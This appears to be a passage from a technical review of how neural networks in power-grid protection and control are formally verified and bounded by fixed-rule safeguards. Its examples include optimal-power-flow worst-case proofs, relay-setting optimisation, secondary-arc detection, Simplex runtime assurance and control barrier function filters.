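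Successful proofs of the first property took an average of 2.7 hours and 37,000 case splits, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. On eight simpler problems involving two of the networks, the general-purpose solver Gurobi solved three and reached its four-hour limit on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

The time also depends on the size of the region. At one test point, proving that small changes couldn't alter the advice took six seconds when each input could vary by 0.01 and four hours when each could vary by 0.1.

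The counterexample for the last property showed a mismatch with the lookup table that simulations had also shown, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it. But they judged the 35 networks that broke the second property to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may continue to advise a turn when the other aircraft is far away, which the property was too strict to allow.

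### Protection schemes and security classifiers

Published proofs about protection are much rarer than tests. Mederer, Kordowich and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of neural network based power system protection schemes*, use a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) to check a network's decisions over whole input regions. They show the results on an R-X diagram, whose axes are resistance and reactance, the two components of impedance. Protection engineers already draw the zones of distance relays on such diagrams, so they could compare the region where a network is certain to trip with the 32-ohm zone of the relay it might replace.

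This partly answers the PSRC working group's complaint that learned quantities lose their relation to the physics. But many different waveforms can give the same impedance, so if a network uses raw samples, a shaded area on the diagram is a guarantee only for the waveforms the engineer included in the proof.

*Smart Grid Security* (2024) verifies a different kind of protection function, a learned agent that activates protection schemes during an attack on the grid. The verifier calculates the range of outputs that the agent's network can produce from a set of inputs, then checks that this range doesn't overlap an unsafe set, which the study defines by a frequency outside 58 to 62 Hz. A real grid's frequency also depends on its generators and loads, so a proof about the network alone cannot guarantee that the frequency will stay within those limits.

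Researchers have done more work on security classifiers. An operating point is secure if the grid as a whole can withstand a specified set of disturbances, such as those in the N-1 rule. A trained classifier can label operating points much faster than a simulation can check them.

*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), which describes itself as the first verification framework for power systems, tested such classifiers on grids with 9, 14 and 162 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. The 9-bus classifier had three hidden layers of 50 units, and the 162-bus classifier had four of 100. The solver hadn't finished checking the larger classifier after 50 minutes. After the researchers retrained it with most of its weights set to zero, the same check took 22 seconds. So a developer who plans to verify a network should design it for verification from the start.

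A proof that a classifier labels a whole region "secure" shows only that the label is constant there. Someone still has to determine whether the label is correct, by simulation or from the grid's equations. The proof is useful near a point that an engineer has already simulated, because it shows that a small measurement error won't change the label.

*Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* uses verification before accepting a control action. Its network predicts a stability index, where a positive value means the system is stable. The verifier must show that the predicted index stays positive throughout a set of inputs, not only at the planned operating point.

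Measurement errors also matter in state estimation, which reconstructs the voltages across a grid from limited measurements. *Analytical Verification of Performance of Deep Neural Network Based Time-Synchronized Distribution System* (2023) used a MILP to find how much small input changes could alter a neural estimator's output on a modified 34-node grid. The resulting error was larger than the error on the unaltered test data, so test results alone could give operators false confidence, according to the study. The paper also applied the method to a large real distribution system, but the method's running time still grows exponentially.

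*A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) relied on empirical checks for medium-sized grids because formal verification takes much more computation as the system grows. Faster tools partly address this problem. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) adapted α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors, to include the grid's equations and check many limits in one run. The study reports speeds more than 100 times those of Gurobi.

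### Worst-case errors in optimal power flow

The most detailed results are for optimal power flow, a planning task outside protection. It finds the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand without exceeding any generator or line limit. A neural network can approximate the answer faster than a conventional solver, but its answer may break a limit. The task suits formal proof because the equipment limits define the properties to prove, and the expected range of each load defines the input region over which to prove them.

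*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) tested networks with three hidden layers of 50 units on seven grids of 9 to 300 buses. It used the DC version of the problem, a linear approximation of the grid's equations. Each load could vary independently between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum. The researchers solved 100,000 examples for each grid, used 80 percent of them for training, and compared the largest violation in all the examples with the largest that a MILP could find anywhere in the region. The table gives averages over five trained networks for four of the grids:

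| Grid | Generator limit: worst in data (MW) | Generator limit: proven worst (MW) | Line limit: worst in data (MW) | Line limit: proven worst (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 57 buses | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 buses | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 buses | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the largest generator violation in each test example averaged 8.2 megawatts, and the worst in 100,000 examples was 149 megawatts. The proven worst case was 998 megawatts, nearly a quarter of the grid's maximum load. The proven worst line violation was almost 33 times the largest in the data. The 57-bus result is more encouraging because it proves that no combination of loads in the region would make those networks overload a line.

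These proofs took an average of about five minutes per network on a laptop, most of it spent tightening bounds. The researchers had set 80 percent of the weights to zero and fixed many units as always active or always inactive, leaving about 65 of the 150 to split into cases. Finding how much more the network's answer could cost than the cheapest one took longer, because the solver also had to include the conditions for the cheapest answer. On the 162-bus and 300-bus grids, it couldn't finish within three hours.

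The counterexamples also showed that, in about half of the evaluations, the worst generator violation occurred at the one generator that makes up any difference between the predicted generation and the load. The worst inputs lay at the edge of the region. When the researchers narrowed the range of each load from 60–100 percent to 68–92 percent without retraining, every worst-case figure for three of the grids fell below a fifth of its original value. A developer can therefore train a network on a wider range of loads than it will handle in service, which is similar to setting a relay's reach short of the end of the line.

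Changing the training objective also helps. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) penalised violations of generator limits during training and reduced the worst-case generator violation by at least 25 percent on grids of 39, 118 and 162 buses. The penalty doesn't directly limit violations away from the training points, so the study still needed a MILP to establish the worst case.

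In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) instead calculate a bound on the worst violation at each stage of training and adjust the weights to reduce it. They use bound propagation because an exact solution at every training step would take too long. They also use the full, non-linear AC equations and test their method on grids of 57 to 793 buses. They report substantial reductions in worst-case violations and claim the first complete verification of all operational constraints for large networks of this kind.

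Giraud and colleagues count a certificate as verification if it proves that every quantity stays within its limit, or if it proves only that violations can't exceed a certain size. A cap on a line's overload may be enough for a planner who can leave spare capacity, but it would be less useful for a relay, which either trips or doesn't.

What a network predicts affects what a verifier can prove. Giraud and colleagues compare two designs. In the first, the network predicts generator settings and a conventional program calculates the resulting voltages. The program balances generation and demand exactly, but it works by repeated approximation, and a verifier cannot carry bounds through it. In the second, the network predicts the voltage at every bus, and fixed formulas then give the currents and power flows. A verifier can check a line using only the voltages at its two ends. But this network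 has many more outputs, which loosen the bounds, and its errors can leave generation and demand slightly unbalanced. Giraud and colleagues accept an imbalance of up to 1 percent across the system.

### Choosing the property and the region

A verifier can only check properties that somebody has written down. In ACAS Xu, counterexamples showed that one property was too strict. A missing property is more dangerous because no counterexample can reveal it. An engineer can describe a fault detector's whole task in words, but if the engineer could also write it as a formula over raw measurements, there would be little need for a neural network.

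Proving a property that covers only part of a network's behaviour can still rule out specific dangerous errors. For example, a fault detector must not trip on normal load. A proof of this would address a known cause of the 2003 blackout, though it would not show that the detector catches faults.

The region is harder to define for faults than for loads. Recorded faults are isolated points in the space of possible measurements, and a small box around each one covers only slight variations of that fault. A box large enough to contain every real fault would also contain waveforms that no grid could produce, and a verifier might reject a good detector because it fails on one of these impossible waveforms.

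Engineers can avoid some of these impossible waveforms by describing the region with physical quantities. On a line that carries up to 600 amperes in normal service, a steady current at the grid's frequency has the form:

*i(t) = a cos ωt + b sin ωt*

The numbers a and b determine the size and timing of the wave, and the grid's frequency fixes ω. Every sample of the current is a linear function of a and b, so the engineer can put this formula in front of the detector as an extra layer. If the three phases are balanced, the same two numbers determine all three currents, and two more determine the voltages. The verifier would then search over four numbers instead of 120 samples. A practical target for the methods above would be the claim that the detector never trips on steady, balanced load up to 600 amperes within a stated voltage range.

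Fault currents are harder to describe with a formula than load currents. They contain components that decay at rates set by the line and the source, and inverter control software adds behaviour that the manufacturer may not disclose. Proving that a detector stays inactive under load should therefore be easier than proving that it detects every fault.

Another approach, taken in *VeriFlow*, is to model which inputs are likely to occur. This could exclude impossible waveforms without a physical formula, but the proof would depend on a second model fitted to data, which may also exclude rare faults because they are unlikely.

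A region can also make the worst case too pessimistic by including unlikely combinations of inputs. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, the worst case on the 118-bus grid could combine very different levels at each of 99 loads, although real loads tend to rise and fall together. The engineer can exclude many unlikely combinations with further linear constraints, such as a limit on how much neighbouring loads may differ. Each constraint needs justification, because the proof would not cover an excluded combination that later occurs.

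### From the proof to the installed relay

Most proofs treat a network as a formula in exact arithmetic, but a relay's processor rounds its results. The verifier may round too. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding error don't guarantee a correct proof.

A margin between the network's maximum output and the trip threshold protects against small rounding errors. In the two-unit detector, the true maximum is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.3, so an error of a millionth cannot cause a trip. The margin may be too small if a manufacturer stores the weights with only a few bits to save memory. In slides on safe neural control, Manino distinguishes a controller's continuous behaviour from its quantised behaviour, in which values can change only in steps. Quantisation can create a "dead zone" in which small changes in the input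 no longer change the output and the controller loses its influence over the system. The safest response is to verify the quantised network that the relay will run.

Verifiers can contain errors. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) tests them on problems whose correct answer is known. Such tests can expose a faulty verifier but cannot prove that a verifier is sound. A stronger safeguard is to have the verifier record its proof and a much simpler program check it. Engineers would then need to trust only the checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cites work on a certified checker of this kind.

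Even a correct proof for the exact code starts at the network's input, so it doesn't cover how that input was measured. If a current transformer saturates, the samples may fall outside the region the proof covers. The engineer can widen the region to include measurement errors of a known size, but this makes the proof harder and may reveal counterexamples outside the original region.

Retraining a network voids any proof about it, even when the retraining is meant to fix a counterexample, just as it restarts the count in a failure-free test. IEEE Power & Energy Magazine describes a loop in which developers add misclassified points to the training data with the correct labels, retrain the network and verify it again until they are satisfied. The verifier has to repeat every proof in each round, including those that succeeded earlier.

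Repeating a proof is often much easier than repeating a statistical test. The regions and properties stay the same, and the optimal-power-flow proofs took minutes, while collecting another 2,995 real faults could take a utility years. The developer can also try to prove that the old and new networks behave equivalently, the problem that *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) addresses. Such a proof would help when a manufacturer compresses a network without intending to change its decisions, but it is less useful when the manufacturer retrains the network to change them. In either case, the new version may still need fresh approval.

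## Fixed-rule safeguards around a learned component

Engineers have to repeat a proof about a network whenever its weights change, but they can avoid much of this work by using a fixed-rule safeguard to limit what the network's output can do. The safeguard is a conventional function that checks, limits or replaces the output of a learned component, and engineers verify it separately. If it works for any output the network might produce, retraining may change how well the system performs but doesn't invalidate the safety argument.

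### Five levels of authority

How much the safeguard has to do depends on how much authority the model has:

| Authority | What the model may do | What can stop a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Offline design | Propose settings for a conventional relay | An engineer reviews the settings before anyone installs them |
| Advice | Warn or recommend while the grid is running | An operator can disregard it |
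| Permission or blocking | Allow or prevent one specified action | Other criteria can outvote it, and it cannot start any other action |
| Action within limits | Issue commands to equipment | A fixed rule corrects or rejects commands that break a limit |
| Trip decision | Order a breaker to open | Nothing stops a false trip, and only backup protection covers a missed one |

*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) ranks grid automation by how much of the work people do, from dispatch by phone to full autonomy. That ranking suits a control room, but nobody can intervene in a relay's decision, so ranking systems by what the model's output can cause is more useful for protection.

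The PSRC working group describes a classifier that would only give advice. Whenever a relay operates, the classifier examines synchronised measurements and raises a flag if it finds no sign of a fault, which suggests a false trip. A wrong flag wastes an engineer's time but does not open a breaker. The classifier was still hard to build from field data, because the developers had 1,013 usable recordings of disturbances from a US utility but the utility's log covered only 84 of them.

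An engineer can also allow a model to act only when measurements fall within a certain range. Porawagamage and colleagues suggest confining a model to a region of the R-X diagram and adding it to a simpler protection principle. On the 40-ohm line, for example, a model could act only when the relay measures between 32 and 40 ohms, where the relay would otherwise wait 0.3 seconds before tripping. The model could trigger an immediate trip in that range but could not block the delayed one. If the model missed a fault, the relay would still trip after 0.3 seconds. If the model triggered a trip wrongly, it could disconnect the line for a fault beyond station B, so the utility would have to test mainly for false trips in that range.

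### Optimising relay settings in Colombia

The working group counted an application as in use if it was part of a product or had solved a real protection problem. Its 2023 report describes two such applications. In one, a utility used an optimisation program to choose the settings of a distance relay.

The case began with a blackout in part of the Colombian grid. A fault occurred on a busbar at a 115-kilovolt substation labelled JM, and the relay at the neighbouring substation, PS, did not trip. The relay's readings did not match the line length in the protection study, so the utility corrected the length to 6 kilometres and needed new settings. Such a short line is difficult to protect. Its reactance was only about 2.6 ohms, and the source behind the relay had 25 times the line's impedance, so the voltage at the relay would be low even for a fault at the far end. The relay also had no communication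 link to JM.

The program searched for settings in four steps:

1. It read the layout of the grid around the line and generated a set of test faults, including some with another element out of service.
2. It calculated an initial group of candidate settings from conventional rules.
3. It simulated the faults with each candidate and scored the relay's response.
4. It created new candidates by differential evolution, which adds the difference between two candidates to a third and keeps the result if it scores better. It then repeated the simulation.

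The score for each fault depends on whether the relay trips on time, too early, too late, wrongly or not at all. The program multiplies this score by a weight for the fault's importance. A single-phase fault on the protected line with less than 10 ohms of resistance has a weight of 1.9, while a two-phase fault on a neighbouring line with more than 100 ohms has a weight of 0.315. The program calculates one total that favours dependability and another that favours security, and the user chooses how much each total counts.

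The best candidate appeared after 22 rounds. The percentages in the table are relative to the line's reactance.

| | Optimised settings | Conventional settings |
|---|---|---|
| Zone 1 reach | 1.85 ohms (71%) | 2.23 ohms (86%) |
| Zone 2 reach | 6.19 ohms (238%) | 3.41 ohms (131%) |
| Zone 3 reach | 8.94 ohms (343%) | 16.43 ohms (631%) |
| Performance score | 50.2% | 27.8% |

The higher score is weak evidence by itself, because the program was searching for settings that maximise it. The results for individual faults are more informative. The conventional settings missed some low-resistance faults on the line and tripped at once for several on neighbouring equipment. The optimised settings covered the line for faults of up to 5 ohms, but zone 1 would also trip for single-phase faults of 4 to 6 ohms on the busbar at JM, which is beyond the end of the line. Analysis of the results revealed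 this defect, and the final settings delayed zone 1 by 100 milliseconds to give other protection time to clear such a fault.

This program did not learn from data, but a learned optimiser could have the same role. The program produced a short list of settings that an engineer could test and change, and the installed relay still worked by fixed rules. However, if the engineers had overlooked the defect, the relay would have tripped wrongly every time such a fault occurred, so the safeguard at this level is the quality of their review.

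### Detecting a secondary arc before reclosing

The other application in use is a neural network in a commercial relay that helps decide when to reconnect a line. Many faults between one phase and ground are temporary. The relays can clear them by opening only the faulty phase at both ends of the line and closing it again after a pause called the dead time, typically less than a second.

Opening the phase extinguishes the main arc, but the two healthy phases can still feed a small current into the arc's path through the capacitance between the conductors, sustaining a secondary arc. If the relay recloses while this arc is burning, the fault returns and the relay disconnects the line permanently.

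The voltage on the open phase shows whether the arc is still burning. An arc distorts the voltage because its resistance varies with the current. After the arc goes out, the open conductor behaves like a capacitor and the voltage becomes a smooth wave. Conventional algorithms detect this change from the voltage's harmonics or phase angle. But arcs vary with conditions, so the developers added a neural network that classifies the waveform itself. The example network in the report has nine neurons in three layers. Most of its training data came from simulations, and customers around the world supplied many recordings of real secondary arcs.

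The relay multiplies the result of each criterion by a weight and combines the weighted results. The working group doesn't publish the weights, but suppose they are 0.3 for harmonics, 0.3 for phase angle and 0.4 for the network, and the relay needs a total above 0.5 to conclude that the arc has gone out. The network's result alone is then not enough for that conclusion, and the two conventional criteria together can outweigh it.

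The function affects only reclosing, not the original trip. If it indicates that the arc has gone out while it is still burning, the relay recloses onto a fault and has to trip again, which subjects the grid to a second short circuit. If it indicates an arc that no longer exists, the phase stays open longer than necessary. A relay with a fixed dead time already makes both errors, because it waits equally long whatever the arc does. In the working group's example, detecting the end of the arc would have let the relay reclose after 0.5 seconds instead of 1.2.

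The published evidence of the network's accuracy is three recordings. In one, the arc went out about 300 milliseconds after the trip. In another, it burned throughout the dead time, and in the third it went out and reignited. The network's output was correct each time, though less steady after the arc reignited. The working group gives no error rate, so its view that combining the criteria minimises the risk is based on the design rather than on published statistics.

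It is less clear what utilities have deployed since 2023. The working group listed only applications that it knew of or had evaluated. In its summary of the report, PSRC describes widespread use as "at a very early stage" and says it has approval to update the report within three to four years. Outside protection, Shamseldein wrote in 2026 that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to control something by trial and error, was still virtually absent from real control rooms.

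### Combining a relay with a model

A utility that wants a learned detector to influence trips can combine it with a conventional relay. Suppose the relay misses 1 percent of faults and trips falsely for 2 percent of harmless disturbances, while the detector misses 0.5 percent and trips falsely for 1 percent, and that their errors are independent.

If both must agree before the breaker opens, a false trip requires both to be wrong, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.02 percent. But the pair detects a fault only if both detect it, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.995, so it misses 1.495 percent of faults. If either can open the breaker, the pair misses only 0.01 × 0.005, or 0.005 percent, of faults, but the probability of a false trip rises to 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or 2.98 percent.

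Now suppose the errors overlap as much as possible, so that the relay misses every fault the model misses and trips falsely whenever the model does.

| Arrangement | Missed trips | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| Relay alone | 1% | 2% |
| Model alone | 0.5% | 1% |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 1.495% | 0.02% |
| Either can trip, independent errors | 0.005% | 2.98% |
| Both must agree, shared errors | 1% | 1% |
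| Either can trip, shared errors | 0.5% | 2% |

If errors are fully shared, neither combination is better than the model alone. Requiring both to agree on a trip doubles the missed trips and leaves false trips at 1 percent, while accepting a trip from either doubles the false trips and leaves missed trips at 0.5 percent.

Even a small overlap in errors removes much of the gain. If only a tenth of the model's false trips coincide with the relay's, a scheme that requires both to agree trips falsely for 0.1 percent of disturbances, five times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Some overlap is likely because both functions normally use the same instrument transformers, and a saturated current transformer distorts the input of both. High-resistance faults are also hard for both to detect.

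To show with 95 percent confidence that a learned component and its fixed-rule safeguard would both miss the same fault no more than 0.005 percent of the time, a utility would need to record about 60,000 faults without both missing one. State Grid's high-voltage lines have about 2,000 faults a year, so collecting that many would take about 30 years.

Requiring agreement suits a utility mainly concerned about false trips. Khaw, Jahromi and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Learning-Based Cyberattack Detection System for Transmission Protective Relays*, use it against attackers who feed false measurements to a relay to make it disconnect a healthy line. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on current and voltage waveforms from line faults. A waveform that the network reconstructs poorly doesn't resemble those faults and may be part of an attack.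 The detector works alongside the relay's own logic and cannot start a trip. But it could also flag a real fault unlike any in the training data as an attack, and blocking the trip would then leave the fault on the line.

Accepting either output makes more sense where the model can detect faults that the relay cannot. A broken conductor lying on ice may draw too little current to operate an overcurrent relay, but it can still start a fire or electrocute someone. The PSRC working group describes a 1991 project at New York State Electric & Gas in which developers trained a neural network on more than 300 sets of field data to detect such faults. The network distinguished a conductor on ice from normal operation only after the developers included the rate of change of the current. The relay would miss almost all of these faults, so every one the network detects is a gain. However, the network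 adds its own false trips to the relay's, so the utility needs to set a limit on false trips for the two combined.

### Switching to a verified fallback

A controller that adjusts equipment continuously allows another kind of safeguard, because one bad command usually leaves time to correct it. In the Simplex architecture, also called runtime assurance, a monitor switches between an unverified controller and a simpler one that engineers have verified. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running. The procedure repeats at every control step:

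1. The unverified controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor calculates which states the plant could reach before the next step if it took this action.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the plant safe from all of those states, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately.
5. When the plant is well inside the safe region again, the monitor can return control to the unverified controller.

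The monitor has to switch to the fallback before the danger arises, while recovery is still possible. Suppose a learned controller influences the flow on a line with a limit of 500 megawatts. The flow can rise by at most 20 megawatts a minute, and the monitor checks it once a minute. The fallback needs a minute to take effect, and the flow may keep rising during that time, so the fallback is only certain to prevent an overload if it starts at 480 megawatts or below. Since the flow could rise by 20 megawatts before the next check, the monitor has to switch if the flow exceeds 460 megawatts.

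The fallback doesn't have to match the learned controller's performance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. The fallback may be slower or more expensive to run, or it may just stop the machine, so engineers can choose one simple enough to verify.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive the switching rule mathematically. Their proof uses a barrier certificate, a function h of the plant's state that is negative in every unsafe state. It also satisfies a condition on its rate of change, which ensures that once h is positive, the fallback keeps it positive. The monitor predicts the value of h one control step ahead and subtracts the largest possible error in the prediction. It switches to the fallback if:

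*predicted h − largest prediction error ≤ 0*

It also switches if the plant is so close to the edge of its operating range that the error bound might not hold.

They tested this rule on a simulated microgrid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the solar inverter's voltage, which had to stay within 3 percent of 480 volts. The fallback was a droop controller, a conventional design that adjusts voltage in proportion to changes in power. In one configuration, the network reached the target voltage in an average of 67.5 milliseconds, compared with 102.3 for the fallback. The monitor never intervened in 100 runs of each configuration.

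To test the monitor itself, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched after an average of 127.4 control steps. Without it, the voltage would have exceeded the limit after 130.2 steps. The monitor therefore switched about 9 milliseconds before the violation would have occurred, when the voltage was only 0.46 percent below the limit, so the faulty controller could use almost all of the safe range.

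The proof applies to a mathematical model of the microgrid that ignores power-line dynamics. The average voltages in this model and in a more detailed simulator differed by at most 0.12 percent, which supports the proof for that simulated grid. An installed system would need the same comparison with real equipment. Communication delays also matter. In these tests, the network ran on a computer outside the university, and each command arrived one control step late.

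### Correcting one action at a time

Simplex replaces the whole controller even if only one command is slightly too strong. A safety filter instead replaces each unsafe command with the nearest permitted one. Most filters proposed for power grids use a control barrier function, which limits how fast the system may approach a boundary and tightens that limit as the system gets closer.

On the 500-megawatt line, let u be the commanded rate of change in megawatts per minute. The filter could solve this problem at every step:

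*minimise (u − u_model)² subject to u ≤ 0.2 × (500 − flow)*

At a flow of 450 megawatts, the constraint allows a rise of up to 10 megawatts a minute. If the model proposes 5, the filter changes nothing, and if it proposes 20, the filter issues 10. At 490 megawatts the filter allows a rise of at most 2 megawatts a minute, and at 500 it allows no increase. If an outage elsewhere pushed the flow to 520, the filter would require a reduction of at least 4 megawatts a minute.

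In *Power System CBFs*, Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) designed such a filter to keep frequency and voltage within limits. It adjusts the commands of an existing controller as little as possible. They also calculated in advance a boundary that encloses every state the grid and filter together could reach. If this boundary stays inside the limits, the grid is safe for all disturbances of the assumed size. They demonstrated the method on two standard test grids, one with 39 buses.

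In *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting*, Rathnayake and Geng (2026) use a filter to keep an inverter's current below a hard limit. The filter works with any controller whose output doesn't jump when its input changes slightly. A ReLU network meets this condition, although the study tested only conventional controllers. The filter enforced the limit with each of them, but the inverter recovered faster with a better controller.

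A filter works only if the equipment can carry out the corrected command. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) tested filters that use only local measurements of frequency and its rate of change. In detailed simulations of the 39-bus grid, the filters helped contain frequency swings, but the frequency could still cross its limit if the filter reacted too slowly or the inverters had no more power to supply.

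*Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) warns that calculating a rate of change directly from a frequency measurement amplifies the measurement's noise. Filtering the noise delays the measurement, so engineers have to design the measurement and the filter together.

### A safeguard in simulated grid operation

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests what a safeguard adds to a learned controller that changes a grid's layout to prevent overloads. Before each action, the safeguard simulates the next time step and rejects the action if it would overload a line. Malik disconnected a line on a small 14-bus grid and measured how many steps, up to 200, each controller kept the grid running. A loading of 1 means a line is at its thermal limit. The figures are averages over 20 runs.

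| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Rejected actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50.35 | 1.21 | – |
| Learned controller with safeguard | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with safeguard | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The safeguard tripled the survival time of the simple controller but did not keep the lines within their limits, even though the paper describes it as enforcing hard constraints. It replaced each rejected action with no action, which probably explains the failure, since doing nothing doesn't help if the outage has already overloaded a line. The two-level controller, in which a learned policy chooses among broad changes to the layout, did much better and rarely needed the safeguard, so most of the improvement in peak loading came from better decisions.

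Another weakness is that the safeguard checks only one step ahead. In normal operation, the grid survived 164 steps under the learned controller without a safeguard, but only 102 under random actions with the safeguard. Each random action passed the safeguard's check, but together they led to a state from which the grid could not recover. A Simplex monitor would have to check whether the grid could recover as well as whether any lines were immediately overloaded.

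On a larger grid of 118 buses, the safeguard made little difference. The simple controller survived all 200 steps without it, with a peak loading of 0.88, and the full system also survived, with a peak of 0.87. The results need independent confirmation because the paper is a single-author preprint with drafting notes still in the text, and it describes the response to a rejected action in two different ways.

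### Hazards the designers did not list

A safeguard checks only the conditions its designers wrote down. Shamseldein's frequency controller shows how even carefully designed checks can miss a serious hazard. Its neural network proposes new outputs for 48 generators on a simulated 140-bus grid based on the north-eastern United States and nearby parts of Canada. One fixed check rejects proposals that would overload a line or push a voltage out of range. Another treats all the generators as a single machine and predicts the frequency over the next second. It rejects a proposal if the frequency would fall to 59.4 Hz, where automatic load shedding begins, or change faster than 0.5 Hz per second. If a proposal fails either check, the conventional controller takes over.

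Shamseldein reports that this system reduced the accumulated control error by more than 99 percent compared with the conventional controller. He also claims that the fallback kept worst-case performance in simulation no worse than the industry's usual standard. But generators in different regions can swing against each other while the average frequency hardly changes, and the check cannot detect these oscillations because it models the grid as a single machine. The fallback therefore limits only the harm that the two checks can predict. Shamseldein acknowledges this gap and analyses the oscillations separately, but the safeguard doesn't check for them during operation.

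Mathematical guarantees have similar gaps. Albustami and colleagues assume that the grid behaves smoothly and leave out abrupt events, such as switching or equipment reaching a hard limit. Many dangerous situations on a grid involve these events. Load shedding, a conventional safeguard, had the same weakness when it failed to stop the Iberian blackout.

This objection applies to any protection function, and a safeguard still helps against the hazards it covers. But because of the objection, engineers should analyse the hazards of the whole system, including those the learned component introduces. For example, a conventional frequency controller might never issue a command that makes two regions oscillate against each other, so engineers would not have needed a check for such commands before.

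When a safeguard can correct a model's actions, a good safety record is weak evidence that the model is safe on its own. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) reports few voltage violations during training, but the executed actions included corrections to unsafe proposals. The paper therefore does not present this result as proof that its learned policy would be safe alone. A utility should record the model's original proposals as well as the corrected ones, or it will have no basis for deciding whether to give the model more authority.

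### Caution and frequent switching

A very cautious safeguard could intervene so often that the learned component brings no benefit. In Simplex, the learned controller can act only where engineers have proved that the fallback can recover. If they can prove this for only half of the recoverable states, the learned controller cannot act in the other half. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this limit for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They prepare several fallback controllers and calculate the safe region for the current conditions instead of using one region for all conditions.

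Evidence suggests that a safeguard need not reduce performance much. In simulated robot tasks, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) found that a learned controller with a valid filter had no safety violations and performed at least as well as controllers without one. With an approximate filter, violations became less frequent but still occurred. The microgrid monitor also let the learned controller operate across nearly the whole safe range. Both results depended on an accurate simulation of the plant. When engineers know less about a grid, they have to allow for larger prediction errors, so the safeguard has to intervene earlier.

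Frequent intervention can itself be dangerous. Switching too quickly between two controllers can make a plant unstable, even if each controller is stable on its own. A related problem in filters is chattering, where the command jumps back and forth near a limit. On a grid, repeated jumps could wear out equipment or excite oscillations.

The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning to the learned controller than for leaving it. On the 500-megawatt line, the monitor switches to the fallback above 460 megawatts. If it returned control only below 420, the flow would need at least two minutes to climb back and cause another switch. Damare and colleagues similarly return control only when another switch is unlikely for a chosen number of steps. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be safe and stable before control returns. A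 wider gap between the two thresholds reduces switching but leaves the slower fallback in control for longer.

### Functions without a safe fallback

All these designs need a safe fallback. The secondary-arc function falls back on a fixed dead time, and frequency control falls back on the conventional controller. The PSRC working group recommends a "plan B" wherever the failure of a learned function could compromise the grid's security. Its examples include duplicate computers, networks and sensors. If a working model gives a wrong output, a different function has to take over, because duplicate equipment doesn't correct the error.

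The trip decision is the hardest case because neither tripping nor waiting is always safe. It also leaves no time for the gradual correction that Simplex and filters rely on. If a breaker opens on a healthy line, the grid loses that line at least until the breaker recloses. A monitor would have to check each trip decision before the breaker opens, within a few milliseconds and from the same measurements. That would make it another fault detector, with its own missed and false trips.

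Where a conventional relay still works well, it can serve as the fallback, but the utility has little reason to add a model. A model is most needed where inverters supply too little fault current for the relay to be reliable, which also makes the relay a poor fallback. In that case, the utility could restrict the model to speeding up trips that slower backup protection would make anyway, provided the backup can still detect the fault. If the backup cannot, the utility needs an independent source of information, such as measurements from the other end of the line.

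## Written procedures, human operators and escalation

When a decision takes minutes rather than milliseconds, a utility can have an operator follow a written procedure to guard against a learned component's errors. The protection this gives depends on whether the operator has the time, information and skill to recognise a wrong recommendation.

### What a procedure does for other people

In the procedure for returning a line to service, the operator may not energise the line until the field supervisor confirms that every crew has left it. Crews can work on the conductors because they know what the control room will and will not do. Staff at the far end of the line also know which breaker will close first.

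A model might recommend energising the line from station B instead of station A because the voltage at B is steadier. This may be the better choice electrically, but the people at B expect their breaker to stay open until the end. An unexpected action can injure someone even if it would have been safe had everyone known about it. The operator therefore has to tell everyone affected before departing from the sequence, which takes some of the time the model saved.

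The procedure also specifies who decides. An operator who accepts 99 out of 100 recommendations still has formal authority, but the model's output in effect determines most of the decisions. After an accident, the operator can say that the tool recommended the action, and the supplier can say that the tool only gave advice. A procedure can prevent this dispute by naming who must check each recommendation and stating what the check involves.

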